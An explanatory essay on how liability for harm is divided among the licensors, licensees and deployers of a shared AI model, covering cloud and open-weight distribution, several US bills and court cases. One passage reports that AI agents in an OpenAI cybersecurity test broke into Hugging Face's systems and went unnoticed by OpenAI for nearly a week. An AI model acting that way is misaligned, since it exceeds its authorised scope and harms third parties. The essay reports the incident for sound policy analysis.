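# Who answers for harm when one AI model is licensed to several companies

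## How one model comes to run in many companies' products

A large AI model consists mainly of weights, the numbers that a computer adjusts during training until the model behaves roughly as its developer wants. Anyone who has a copy of the weights can run the model. Because a leading model is expensive to train but costs almost nothing to copy, developers have good reason to use one model in many products. OpenAI runs its models in ChatGPT and also sells them to other businesses, and Anthropic does the same with Claude. The buyers build the models into their own products, and some sell those products to hospitals or banks, whose patients and customers may never learn whose model they used.

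The licensor is the company that developed the model and licenses it to others. A licensee is a company that has the right to run the model, adapt it or build on it. A deployer is a company that uses the model or a product built on it. One company can be all three, for different models.

When such a product harms someone, courts and legislatures have to decide which of these companies pays, which must report the incident and which should have tested for the fault beforehand. Some writers would hold the licensor responsible for its model wherever it runs, and some would hold the deployer responsible. Others would give each role its own duties, as the EU's AI Act does, or hold every company in the chain liable together, or let the companies divide responsibility by contract. Much of this disagreement is about who could have seen the danger and who could have removed it, which depends on how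 the licensor shares the model.

### Four ways to share a model

A licensor can keep the weights and sell access to the model, give a copy of the weights to a cloud company, deliver them to a customer's own servers, or publish them for anyone to download. The table shows what each company can do technically. Licence terms can add or remove contractual powers.

| | Licensor's servers | Copy at a cloud host | Licensee's own servers | Open download |
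|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees the use | Licensor; each customer sees its own traffic | Customer; the host, as far as it keeps records | Licensee, as far as it keeps records | Whoever runs the copy |
| Who can change the model | Licensor | Host; the licensor only by delivering a new version | Licensee | Anyone |
| Who can push a correction | Licensor, for all customers at once | Licensor supplies it, host installs it | Licensor supplies it, licensee decides | Nobody; each holder must fetch it |
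| Who can shut it off | Licensor | Host | Licensee | Each holder, for its own copy |

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells Claude in two of these ways. On the Claude Platform on AWS, customers sign in and pay through AWS, but their requests go to Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Introducing the Claude Platform on AWS*, Anthropic operates the service, processes the data outside AWS's systems, and releases new features there on the same day as to its own customers. AWS says that Anthropic also sets the usage limits, and warns buyers that AWS's usual security certifications don't cover the service and that they are responsible for checking it. Customers can steer the model with written instructions but never hold its weights.

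On the other service, Amazon Bedrock, AWS runs the copies of the model itself. AWS's *Data protection* explains that after a developer delivers its model, AWS copies the software into accounts that AWS owns, with one account per developer in each region. Developers have no access to these accounts, so Anthropic cannot see the logs or the prompts. If Anthropic finds a fault in Claude, it can correct the copies on its own servers, but on Bedrock it has to deliver a new version and wait for AWS to install it. AWS can also cut off customers who break the terms of use.

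How much AWS itself sees depends on the model. For Claude Fable 5 and its two successors, 5.1 and 5.2, AWS keeps prompts and answers for up to 30 days and may have staff review them, because Anthropic makes human review a condition of access. Anthropic does not receive the material, according to AWS's *Data retention*. For the older Claude Opus 4.8, AWS keeps nothing. For most OpenAI models, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* says that AWS keeps only traffic flagged by an automatic filter, for up to 30 days, and does not pass it to the developer. In June 2026, an earlier version of *Data retention* still required customers of certain models to let AWS share their data with the developer. By November AWS had stopped supporting such sharing, so within half a year a change of terms had altered what the licensor could see of its own model's use. If an injury comes to light six weeks after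 the conversation, the cloud host has probably deleted the record, and only the customer's own logs can show what the model answered.

The best-documented case of a copy running on a customer's own systems is the US Defense Department's use of Claude in classified networks. After a dispute over autonomous weapons and surveillance, the department labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Anthropic challenged the label in court. In April 2026 Anthropic told the judges that it could not manipulate Claude once the model was deployed in those networks, as Newsday (2026) reported, and that it had neither visibility into the deployed model nor any "kill switch", as Axios reported in *Anthropic* (2026). It added that the Pentagon could test models before deploying them. Anthropic made these statements as a litigant, and they helped its case. In September the court ruled for the Pentagon by two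 votes to one, holding that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design", according to Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. A federal judge in California had found that the Pentagon acted illegally in a parallel dispute. Both sides may be right about the technology, because a licensor with no access to a running copy still decides how to build the next version, and the customer has to take that version or go without.

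Apple's use of Google's Gemini is often given as an example of weights on a licensee's servers, but it is a less clear one. In January 2026, Google and Apple jointly announced that the next Apple Foundation Models would be based on Gemini models and Google's cloud technology (Google, 2026). In June, Apple presented five models "custom-built in collaboration with Google". Two run on Apple's devices and three on Private Cloud Compute, Apple's system of secured servers. According to MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026), an Apple executive told reporters that the company uses none of the models that Google deploys to its customers. Another explained that Apple had refined four of the five models through distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs, in this case Gemini's. The fifth and most capable model was described more vaguely,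 as having quality "similar to Gemini frontier models".

Press reports claim more than the companies do. The Information's *Apple Can 'Distill' Google's Big Gemini Model* cites one unnamed person as saying that Apple has complete access to Gemini in its own data centres and can derive smaller models from it. The Financial Times, cited in *Apple's Foundation Models Will Be Gemini*, reported that the deal is a cloud-computing contract, not a licence. So it is not established that an iPhone and a Google product ever run the same weights. A flaw in Gemini could still reach Apple's models through the Gemini answers they were trained on, but an injured iPhone user would struggle to prove this from public information.

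Control over the running models is clearer. Apple's most capable model runs on Nvidia chips in Google's data centres, but *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* states that Apple keeps complete control of the software there and that Apple's devices will trust only software Apple has approved. Google cannot change that software. Apple also promises that nobody, including Apple, stores or receives users' data. If the system works as promised, neither company can look up the conversation that led to an injury.

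A licensor gives up the most control when it publishes a model's weights. OpenAI has published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, so anyone can download the models, fine-tune them (train them further to change their behaviour) and run them on their own machines. OpenAI can publish a corrected version, but it cannot make anyone install it or find out who holds the old one. AWS also offers both models on Bedrock, where it retains flagged traffic for OpenAI's closed models but not for these two.

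### Dependence on a few developers

One developer's models often reach buyers by several of these routes at once. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, tried to measure how many companies are downstream of a small number of suppliers. They started from 36 model developers, ran monthly Google searches for news of their deals from November 2022 to October 2026, and used a language model to extract from more than 13,000 documents who supplies, funds or works with whom. After filtering, the map holds 4,520 organisations and 37,472 links. The researchers checked 50 extracted relationships by hand, confirming 45 in full, finding one error and leaving four that they could not verify.

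OpenAI's models reach other companies by several overlapping routes. OpenAI serves them through both Google Cloud and Microsoft, IBM rents them when its clients' applications need a larger model, and ByteDance got access through a licence from Microsoft's cloud. If an OpenAI model harmed a ByteDance customer, the supply chain would include at least ByteDance, Microsoft and OpenAI.

The best-connected tenth of 1,204 companies hold 84.6% of the links between companies that concern AI models. By the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a standard measure of concentration that adds up the squares of all shares, the network is as concentrated as one in which about 28 companies held equal shares of the links. Counting every kind of supply, including chips and cloud services, 924 organisations are within two steps downstream of Anthropic and 852 are within two steps downstream of OpenAI. In a ranking of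 organisations by how far upstream they are in the supply of models, the US military and Apple are at the bottom, as buyers.

These figures count publicly documented ties, so a small pilot project can count as much as a contract covering millions of users, and confidential licences are left out. Model developers were also certain to look central because the search started from 36 of them. The evidence for the rising concentration reported in the study's summary is mixed. Two of the study's measures did rise, but so did the number of equal-sized companies implied by the index, which indicates falling concentration. The figures still support the general pattern of a few developers with hundreds of organisations below them. Nobody has published a count of the people who depend on each model, which is the number a court or an insurer would most want.

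### What several licensees add to an ordinary supply chain

Companies have long built on one another's parts and disputed who pays when a part fails. A shared model differs mostly in degree, but the difference is important. A bad batch of brakes affects the cars built in a certain month, whereas a flaw in a model's weights is present in every unmodified copy from the first day, so customers of many unrelated companies can encounter it in the same week.

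The companies are also badly placed to notice the risks. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026), a paper written with funding from Microsoft, points out that the companies adapting a model may work in parallel as well as in sequence, and that none of them has a complete picture. The developer knows the model's weaknesses but not how it is used, and the firms using it may never learn of those weaknesses, most likely because companies further up the supply chain treat that knowledge as confidential. Some risks don't come from any one company, because they arise only when one firm's model interacts with another firm's software.

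When several companies license a model, evidence of a fault is also scattered among them. Suppose ten licensees each receive two complaints in a year about the same strange answer. Each could reasonably blame user error, but someone who saw all twenty complaints would suspect the model. If the licensor cannot see what happens in its licensees' copies, it may know only about the cases in its own app.

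Corrections also spread unevenly. The licensor can fix its own app in an afternoon. A cloud host has to install the new version, a firm that fine-tuned the old weights has to repeat the fine-tuning and its tests, and a firm with its own servers may choose to wait. In the meantime, some copies still have a flaw that the companies know about, so a person harmed in that period has a different complaint from the first victim's, perhaps against a different company.

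### Legal terms and a running example

Proposals for dividing the cost of such harm use five legal terms. A company is liable in *negligence* if it failed to take reasonable care against a foreseeable risk and that failure caused the harm. *Strict liability* requires no proof of carelessness, though under product liability law the victim must still show that a defect in the product caused the injury. Under *joint and several liability*, the victim can collect the full sum from any one of the liable companies. The company that paid then has *recourse*, a right to recover the others' shares, which is worth little if the others are bankrupt. An *indemnity* is a contractual promise to cover another party's losses. It shifts the cost between the companies that signed the contract but does not reduce the victim's claim.

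The proposals are easier to compare on a single set of facts. A licensor sells its own chat app and licenses the same weights to three other companies:

- A cloud host offers the model unchanged to its own business customers.
- A health-software firm fine-tunes the model and sells the resulting product to clinics.
- A phone maker runs the model on its own servers and gives it its own instructions.

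When a question is phrased in a certain rare way, the model gives a wrong drug dose. This harms a patient at one of the clinics and a user of the phone, and each suffers losses of 1 million.

The patient's injury involves the licensor, the health-software firm and the clinic, while the phone user's involves the licensor and the phone maker. The cloud host's copy has no known victim, although it is identical to the one in the licensor's app. The health-software firm hears about the patient and the phone maker hears about the phone user, but neither has any reason to contact the other. In this example, the flaw lies in the weights that all four companies share. In a real lawsuit, the parties would dispute whether it did, because fine-tuning and instructions can make copies of one model behave differently.

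## The case for making the licensor answer for harm

On these facts, the simplest rule would have both victims claim against the licensor. The licensor chose the training data and the design, so its decisions put the wrong dose in the weights. It knows more about the model than anyone else. It can correct the fault in the model itself, while the phone maker and the health-software firm can at best work around it in their own products. It also earns money from every licence, so it can add the expected cost of accidents to the price.

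Supporters of this rule also worry about proof. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, argues that victims cannot prove negligence or a defect when only a few developers have access to the evidence. Its *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) also accuses developers of using contracts to shift liability to smaller firms that can hardly test or fix the model.

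In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, says parents can sue the maker of a defective toy car that injures their child, and asks why AI should be any different. The comparison works well for a company that sells a finished chatbot. But a licensed model is more like a motor that several toy makers buy, and Hawley's example leaves open whether the parents should sue the toy maker or the motor maker.

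### The AI LEAD Act

Hawley and Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, gave their answer in a bill, S. 2937, which they introduced on 29 September 2025, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. The bill, Durbin and Hawley's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development Act*, or AI LEAD Act, classifies AI systems as products and lets victims sue in federal court. Section 101 makes the developer liable on any of four grounds:

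- **Careless design.** The developer failed to take reasonable care and this caused the harm. The victim normally has to prove that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk, unless the design was "manifestly unreasonable".
- **Poor warnings.** The developer gave inadequate instructions or warnings about a risk that it knew of, or should have foreseen, when the product left its control. It need not warn of obvious risks, but the bill presumes that no risk is obvious to a user under 18.
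- **Broken warranty.** The developer made a specific promise about the product, the product did not live up to it, and harm followed.
- **Defect.** The product was unreasonably dangerous when someone used it, or misused it in a foreseeable way. Here the developer is strictly liable, however careful it was and whether or not the victim bought anything from it.

The last ground is the most useful to the patient in the running example, who has no contract with the licensor and cannot find out how it trained the model. In design cases, the bill also lets a court infer a defect from the circumstances if defects ordinarily cause that kind of accident. The patient would still have to show that neither the fine-tuning nor the clinic's own mistake was the sole cause.

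The rules for deployers are much more lenient. Under section 102, a deployer is liable as if it were the developer only if it makes a substantial modification to the product or intentionally misuses it. A use the developer intended counts as neither. If the developer never specified an intended use, a court infers one from the market the developer targeted and how it distributed the product. Under section 102(c), licensing a product does not by itself make a deployer liable for the developer's failings.

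That protection depends on the developer being available to pay. Under section 302, if the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the deployer may have to answer in its place and to the same extent. The deployer can then recover the money from the developer, along with its legal costs. If the developer is in the case and able to pay, the court must dismiss the deployer if the deployer asks, unless section 102 makes the deployer liable in its own right. The bill also requires foreign developers to appoint an agent in the United States who can receive lawsuits, which should leave fewer of them out of reach.

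When both companies contributed to the harm, section 302 makes them "jointly and severally liable", but only "for the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct". The first phrase makes each company liable for the whole sum and the second only for its share, so a court would have to decide which to follow.

The table applies these rules to the running example, assuming the flaw was in the licensor's weights and nobody misused the model on purpose.

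| Company | If the licensor is in court and can pay | If the licensor is insolvent or out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Licensor | Pays both victims, if they prove their case | Pays little or nothing |
| Phone maker | Leaves the case | May have to pay the phone user |
| Health-software firm | Leaves the case, unless the court treats it as a developer | May have to pay the patient |
| Clinic | Leaves the case | May have to pay the patient |
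| Cloud host | Faces no claim, because its copy has hurt nobody | Faces no claim |

The clinic and the health-software firm are both deployers, and the bill does not rank them. If the licensor fails, the patient could therefore pursue the clinic, which had less to do with the model than any other company in the chain.

### Whether a fine-tuner is a developer

The health-software firm is the hardest case under the bill. A change is a substantial modification only if it alters the product's purpose, function, design or intended use and the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated it. The licensor authorised the fine-tuning when it gave the firm the model's weights for that purpose, so the fine-tuning was not a substantial modification, however much it changed the model. Section 102 therefore does not apply.

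The firm may still count as a developer, because the bill's definition covers anyone who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" the product, and its definition of "design" includes fine-tuning. If fine-tuning a model amounts to designing it, the patient can sue the firm directly under section 101. The firm would then answer for carelessness in its own fine-tuning, which seems fair. It would also be strictly liable for selling a defective product, even though the defect was in the weights it had licensed. The bill gives a right of indemnity to deployers that stand in for a missing developer, so it is not clear that one developer could use it against another. The firm would have to recover its money under its licence or state law.

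Treating the firm as a mere deployer also causes trouble if the fine-tuning introduced the wrong dose. The firm would not be liable under section 102, and the judge would have to dismiss it as long as the licensor was in court and solvent. The licensor would then reply that its model was sound when delivered. The patient could lose to both companies under the bill and be left with whatever state law offers. Judges would probably avoid this result by calling the firm a developer, but the sponsors could settle the matter by adding one sentence about authorised fine-tuning.

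The Center for Humane Technology, an advocacy group, supports the bill. Its *New AI LEAD Act Sets Out to Hold Companies Liable* argues that consumers harmed by an AI product have no clear path to accountability. The libertarian magazine Reason opposes the bill, and its *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) predicts that the bill would set back American AI and the economy. Congress has not passed it. According to Durbin and Hawley's section-by-section summary, the bill would apply to every lawsuit filed from the day it became law, even over earlier injuries.

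### The strict liability proposals of autumn 2026

Interest in strict liability grew after July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Chris Painter of the evaluation group METR told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September that about 700 of the roughly 10,000 agents OpenAI had launched in a cybersecurity test took part in the break-in. At that hearing Hawley, who chairs the subcommittee, proposed the principle "if you break it, you pay for it." *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, urged the senators to consider strict liability when AI agents cause injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure. Ohm thought that existing negligence and product liability law might already cover such cases,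 but expected years of confusing court decisions.

OpenAI both built and ran the agents, so the break-in is a good argument for making a company pay for what its own agents do. It is weaker evidence that a licensor should pay for what its model does on a customer's servers.

Hawley's bill is milder than his slogan. It would make AI firms liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), so the licensor and the deployer would each answer for its own conduct. Recklessness usually means ignoring a known, serious risk. That is harder to prove than ordinary carelessness, so the bill would demand less of licensors than the AI LEAD Act, which Hawley also sponsors. Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, had introduced the bill by 1 October, as Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should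 be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. Most of the other Republicans on the subcommittee talked about staying ahead of China.

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft CLAIM Act on 7 October that would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The SAFE AI Act comes closer to strict liability, because it would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Its backers are the Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and one Republican, Celeste Maloy. As of 4 December it was still a discussion draft, and most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

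Hugging Face is clearly a third party, since it had no part in OpenAI's test. But the phone user was using the product that gave the wrong dose. Depending on how the final texts define a third party, a user like that might get no help from either draft.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. Stanciuc (2026), citing Politico in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, likens it to a demand by Socialists and Greens in the European Parliament that AI firms answer for harm as other manufacturers do. Parliament's centre-right replies that the AI Act is enough. A framework limited to such capable models would apply to OpenAI and its closest rivals but not to most smaller developers.

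Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, is the most detailed strict liability text. It classifies developing and releasing frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, as an abnormally dangerous activity, a legal category that traditionally includes blasting and storing explosives. The victim would not have to prove carelessness or a defect, and the developer could not defend itself by arguing that the model acted unexpectedly. In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way* (2026), the writer Keith Porcaro makes a similar case under existing American law, arguing that nobody can fully remove the risk.

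The model bill applies only to catastrophes: at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, a billion dollars of property damage, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Two injuries valued at 1 million each fall far short. But the bill adds up the deaths and injuries that one developer's models cause over twelve months, wherever they happen, which is a sensible way to count harm from a shared defect. Suppose the wrong dose killed 60 patients in clinics and 50 phone users within a year. Neither licensee's product would reach the threshold alone, but together they would, and the licensor would be liable for all 110 deaths.

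The bill also handles the fine-tuning problem more cleanly than the AI LEAD Act does. It exempts cloud hosts, deployers and integrators, and a company that fine-tunes a model can be held liable under the bill only if it is itself a frontier developer. To qualify as one, it must, among other things, have carried out a training run of more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A health-software firm would almost certainly fall below that threshold, though a victim could still sue it under other laws.

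None of these proposals was law in early December 2026. The federal bills lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House wants to rely on lawsuits rather than new rules to keep AI safe, but that experts doubt current US law covers agents that act on their own.

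### Uses the licensor cannot foresee

Licensors object that they cannot foresee everything their customers will do with a model. Often they cannot even see what customers are doing, as with Claude on Amazon Bedrock.

The AI LEAD Act already makes some allowance for this. A developer answers for misuse only if the misuse was reasonably foreseeable, and for missing warnings only if it could have foreseen the risk. It is not strictly liable for harm caused solely by a substantial modification. In the running example, the licensor could hardly claim that medical use was unforeseeable, because it licensed the weights to a health-software company. It could more plausibly claim that it couldn't have foreseen the rare phrasing that triggers the wrong dose, since careful testing might have missed it.

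AI companies have warned the public about the dangers of their own products for years, and the Axios columnists Jim VandeHei and Mike Allen (2026) argue in *Behind the Curtain* that a victim's lawyer can read those warnings to a jury. They expect the companies to answer that they spoke openly about the risks and worked hard to reduce them. The warnings are probably weaker evidence than the columnists suggest. A chief executive's statement that AI could cause a catastrophe does not show that the company could foresee a particular dosing error. Internal test results would be much better proof. VandeHei and Allen also expect company lawyers to press for less candour. If the lawyers succeed, licensees will learn even less about the weaknesses of the models they license.

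Strict liability of the kind in the Future of Life Institute's bill mostly avoids the question of whether the company could have foreseen the harm. Its defenders think an unforeseeable loss should fall on the company that profits from the model, since the victim could do even less about it. But a company can't prevent an accident it couldn't foresee, so in those cases the rule compensates victims without making the model safer.

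The Hugging Face break-in complicates the claim that the licensor knows its model best. Porcaro, citing Reuters, notes that OpenAI took nearly a week to realise that its own agents were responsible. It took this long despite having full access to them. A supporter of licensor liability could answer that OpenAI could have monitored its agents better, and that having to pay for the harm would have given it a reason to invest in doing so. That answer is weaker when the model runs where the licensor is not allowed to monitor it.

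Some critics object to liability in general because its cost may slow innovation. LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, replied in an earlier commentary that strict liability only makes developers pay for the harm they cause. On that view, a model that does more good than harm should remain worth building. But this holds only if the developer collects enough of that benefit as revenue. A licensor may abandon a product that benefits the public if it charges a clinic a few cents for an answer that saves a life but pays $1 million for one that injures a patient.

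### Openly released models

The mismatch is greatest when a company gives its weights away. It earns no licence fees to pay for accidents, and it cannot control the copies. Two of the four reasons for holding the licensor liable, its control over corrections and its profit from every licence, therefore mostly no longer apply. The licensor still chose the training data and the design, and it probably still knows the model best. *Strict liability is gaining traction* (Kahn, 2026) lists a decline in open-source AI among the possible drawbacks of strict liability.

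A company might hesitate to publish weights under the Future of Life Institute's bill, which would make it strictly liable for five years for any reasonably foreseeable catastrophe, including one caused by a model that someone else derived from them. The AI LEAD Act also covers free models, since it applies to "sale or distribution". Its defence of substantial modification would help an open developer less than it seems to, because a change that the developer anticipated does not count as substantial. Anyone who publishes weights can reasonably anticipate that some users will strip out the safeguards. The victim would still have to prove that the model was defective when the developer released it.

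Supporters of liability can accept that companies would publish fewer weights. In an older proposal, LawAI suggested considering strict liability for malicious use of published weights, because people who have the weights can strengthen a model's dangerous abilities and remove its protections. If a model could help someone build a weapon, withholding its weights may be the right decision.

The Future of Life Institute's bill limits open developers' liability to catastrophes, but the bill and the institute's summary differ on which models are covered. According to the summary, the bill covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Under the bill itself, a developer that has carried out one training run of that size is also responsible for its smaller models if they are general-purpose and capable of causing a catastrophe. A large lab that publishes a small model could therefore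 be covered by the bill even though it is exempt according to the summary.

An American rule would also affect foreign open models, mostly through the American companies that use them. If a developer is beyond the reach of US courts, the AI LEAD Act would let the victim sue the American company that deployed the developer's model. That company would have to pay for all the harm caused by a defect in a model it had downloaded for free, so it might instead license a model from a domestic developer that can pay. Any estimate of how many companies would stop publishing or using open weights is a guess, because none of these rules has ever been in force.

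### Licensors in their customers' markets

Kahn also warns that strict liability could push AI companies into their customers' business. In the running example, if the licensor has to pay for dosing errors in clinics, it will want a say in how clinics use the model. It could demand that say in the licence, refuse to license the model for medical use, or sell its own medical product and drop the health-software firm as a customer. Selling its own product would let the licensor control the risk and keep all of the revenue, though it would not reduce its liability.

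However, the licensor can charge more for risky uses. If it expects the health-software firm's product to cause one injury a year at a cost of 1 million, it can add 1 million to the annual fee and leave the firm in business. The firm would then have a reason to reduce the risk, provided that doing so lowered its fee. The AI LEAD Act would not prevent such pricing, though it would prohibit contracts that unreasonably limit the developer's liability.

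But to set the fee, the licensor has to know how often the firm's product goes wrong. If the model runs on the licensor's servers, the licensor can study the traffic. If it runs on the firm's servers, the licensor would have to rely on the firm's reports or guess, and a cautious licensor will guess high. Licensor liability would therefore raise the fee for companies that keep their data to themselves, as hospitals and banks often have good reason to do.

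## The case for making the deployer answer for harm

Supporters of deployer liability would hold a hospital liable for harm caused by a model it uses, because the hospital can find out how often the model goes wrong on its wards. The deployer chose to use the model for this purpose and knows who its users are. It writes the model's instructions, decides whether a person checks the answers, and usually deals with whoever gets hurt. The licensor of a general-purpose model does none of this. The same model can be used to draft a wedding speech or work out a drug dose, so the licensor has no single intended use to design and test for.

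The rule would also be convenient for victims. A patient knows which clinic gave the treatment but may not know whose model the clinic's software contains. The deployer is often the only company that still has a record of the conversation.

Google, which licenses Gemini to other companies, made a similar argument in March 2025, when the Trump administration asked for advice on AI policy. According to EMEA Tribune's *Google calls for weakened copyright and export rules in AI policy proposal* (2025), Google wrote that a developer often "has little to no visibility or control" over how others use its model, and so should not answer for misuse. Google added that even when a developer supplies the model directly, deployers "will often be best placed to understand the risks of downstream uses". This is convincing when a customer runs a copy on its own servers, but less so when the model runs on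 Google's machines, because the limits on what Google sees there come mostly from its own terms.

The Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, wants regulators to focus on the companies that deploy algorithms, which it calls operators, because "operators make the most important decisions about how their algorithms impact society". The comment appears in *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024), which NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, published after a public consultation. The comment is about regulatory oversight, but its reasoning also applies to compensating victims. NTIA saw merit on both sides. Some risks appear only in use, and a deployer's fine-tuning can make a model safer or more dangerous, but developers know things about their models that nobody else does.

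The security expert Bruce Schneier bases his argument on employment and agency law. In *AI and Liability*, Schneier (2026) writes that "AI agents are agents of the person or organization that deploys them" and that the law should treat them that way. A company that hires people to write its summaries is liable for their mistakes, and a doctor who gives dangerous advice is liable for malpractice. If using software removed that liability, businesses would have a reason to replace careful people with less reliable software. This is a good argument for holding the deployer liable, but it does not explain why the licensor should go free.

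Small firms that build on other companies' models have reason to resist taking full responsibility for harm. The App Association, a trade group for small software companies, wants responsibility to depend on what each company knows and how much it can reduce the risk. Under that principle, a small licensee would answer for how it used the model, but probably not for a flaw in the weights.

### Rulings against companies that used a chatbot or a rented model

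Supporters of deployer liability often cite a dispute over an airline ticket. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot said customers could claim the reduction up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket. Another page on the site ruled out claims after travel, and Air Canada refused to refund the difference.

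In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages for negligent misrepresentation. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. Schneier and many others quote Air Canada as calling the chatbot a separate legal entity, but the phrase is Rivers's characterization of the airline's argument.

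The decision is well known, but it supports only a narrow rule. The tribunal hears small claims in British Columbia and, as Business Law Today notes, is not a court. Air Canada never explained how its chatbot worked, and the conversation took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the case may not have involved a licensed model. Nobody asked a supplier to pay. The error was also easy for the deployer to catch, because Air Canada had written the fare policy and could have checked the chatbot's answers against it.

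In February 2024 China's Guangzhou Internet Court ruled against a website that offered an image generator. Bird & Bird's *Liability of AI Service Providers for Copyright Infringement* explains that the site sent its visitors' requests to another company's model over a programming interface. When asked for pictures of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero, the site produced images that closely resembled the copyrighted character. The site blamed the model's provider, but the court rejected that defence, according to Wolters Kluwer's *"Awaken, the warrior of light" What lessons can we learn from Ultraman?*. HFG's *Ultraman defeats AI generated copies* adds that the court classified the site as a provider in its own right under China's rules for generative AI.

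Those rules required the site to stop generating illegal content, correct the problem through measures such as training the model further, and report it to the authorities. A company that rents a model can block requests for "Ultraman", but it usually can't retrain the model. The court therefore held the site to several duties, only some of which it could perform. The sum was only 10,000 yuan, according to Chambers' *Intellectual Property 2026* (2026).

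The Hangzhou Internet Court took a milder approach on 25 September 2024, in a judgment that Hogan Lovells calls significant. The defendant had put other developers' open-source models on its platform and let users train small add-ons to them, including one that drew Ultraman. National Law Review reports that the platform claimed the protection from liability that Chinese law gives platforms for their users' conduct. It lost because it should have known what its users were doing and had not taken effective steps to prevent it. The deployer was therefore liable for its own lack of care, not automatically for everything the models produced. Chambers reports that it had to pay 30,000 yuan.

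The better-known rulings from 2026 involve companies that ran their own models, so they don't settle who pays when one company develops a model and another deploys it. In June a German court held Google liable for false statements in its AI search summaries. A Hangzhou case is more useful because it shows how much depends on the standard of care. A chatbot gave a user the wrong address for a university campus and promised to pay 100,000 yuan if it was mistaken. The user sued for damages and lost. Liang explains in *Hangzhou AI hallucination case* that Chinese courts now ask whether the company was at fault. According to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026), this company was not at fault because it had used the industry's common methods for improving accuracy and had warned users about errors. A deployer that took the same precautions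 with a licensed model could make the same defence, and the victim would then need a claim against someone else.

### The RISE Act

The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025), or RISE Act, would make a developer immune from civil claims over an AI product's errors when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses the product to serve a client. The professional would still answer for their own advice. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the bill on 12 June 2025. She argues in *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), published by her office, that professionals keep their duty to check what the system produces and to stand behind their advice.

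The developer has to earn the immunity:

- **Model card.** Before deployment it must publish, and then maintain, a technical description of the product's training data, tests, intended uses and limitations.
- **Model specification.** It must also publish the instructions that shape the product's behaviour. It may black out trade secrets only if they have nothing to do with safety, and must justify each omission in writing.
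- **Guidance for professionals.** It must clearly describe the product's known weaknesses and the fields in which it is suitable.
- **Updates.** It has 30 days to revise these documents after releasing a new version or discovering a serious new way in which the product fails. If it misses the deadline and the omission causes a later injury, it loses the immunity for that injury.

The immunity would not cover recklessness, wilful misconduct, fraud or knowing misrepresentation. It would override state law where it applies. The bill was to take effect on 1 December 2025, but PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025* shows it still in the Senate Commerce Committee. Like the other federal bills, it is about to lapse.

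In the running example, this bill would not protect the licensor or the phone maker from the phone user's claim, because the phone user consulted no professional. The patient was under a doctor's care, so the licensor could claim immunity from the patient's claim. The health-software firm probably could too, because the bill's definition of a developer includes anyone who modifies an AI product or sells one under their own brand. If both companies had published the required documents, the patient could sue only the doctor and the clinic. Malpractice law generally requires carelessness, and a doctor who checked the dose as well as most colleagues would have might not be careless. The patient would then get nothing, even though the flaw was in the model's weights.

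The 30-day rule could also help keep one licensee's accident from being repeated at another, and no other part of the bill does as much to connect the two. Suppose the phone user is injured first and the developer traces the error to the rare phrasing. To keep its immunity, the developer has to tell professionals about the weakness within 30 days, so the clinic might hear of it before treating the patient. But the deadline starts when the developer discovers the failure, so a developer that never investigates complaints has nothing to disclose.

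### Separate claims over a single flaw

A general rule of deployer liability would be simpler. The phone maker would face the phone user's claim. The clinic and the health-software firm would both face the patient's claim, because the firm put the model into a medical product and the clinic used that product. The licensor would owe nothing for either injury. It would be liable only if someone got the wrong dose from its own chat app, because there it is the deployer. If the cloud host's copy hurt someone, the business customer using it would normally be the first to answer for the harm.

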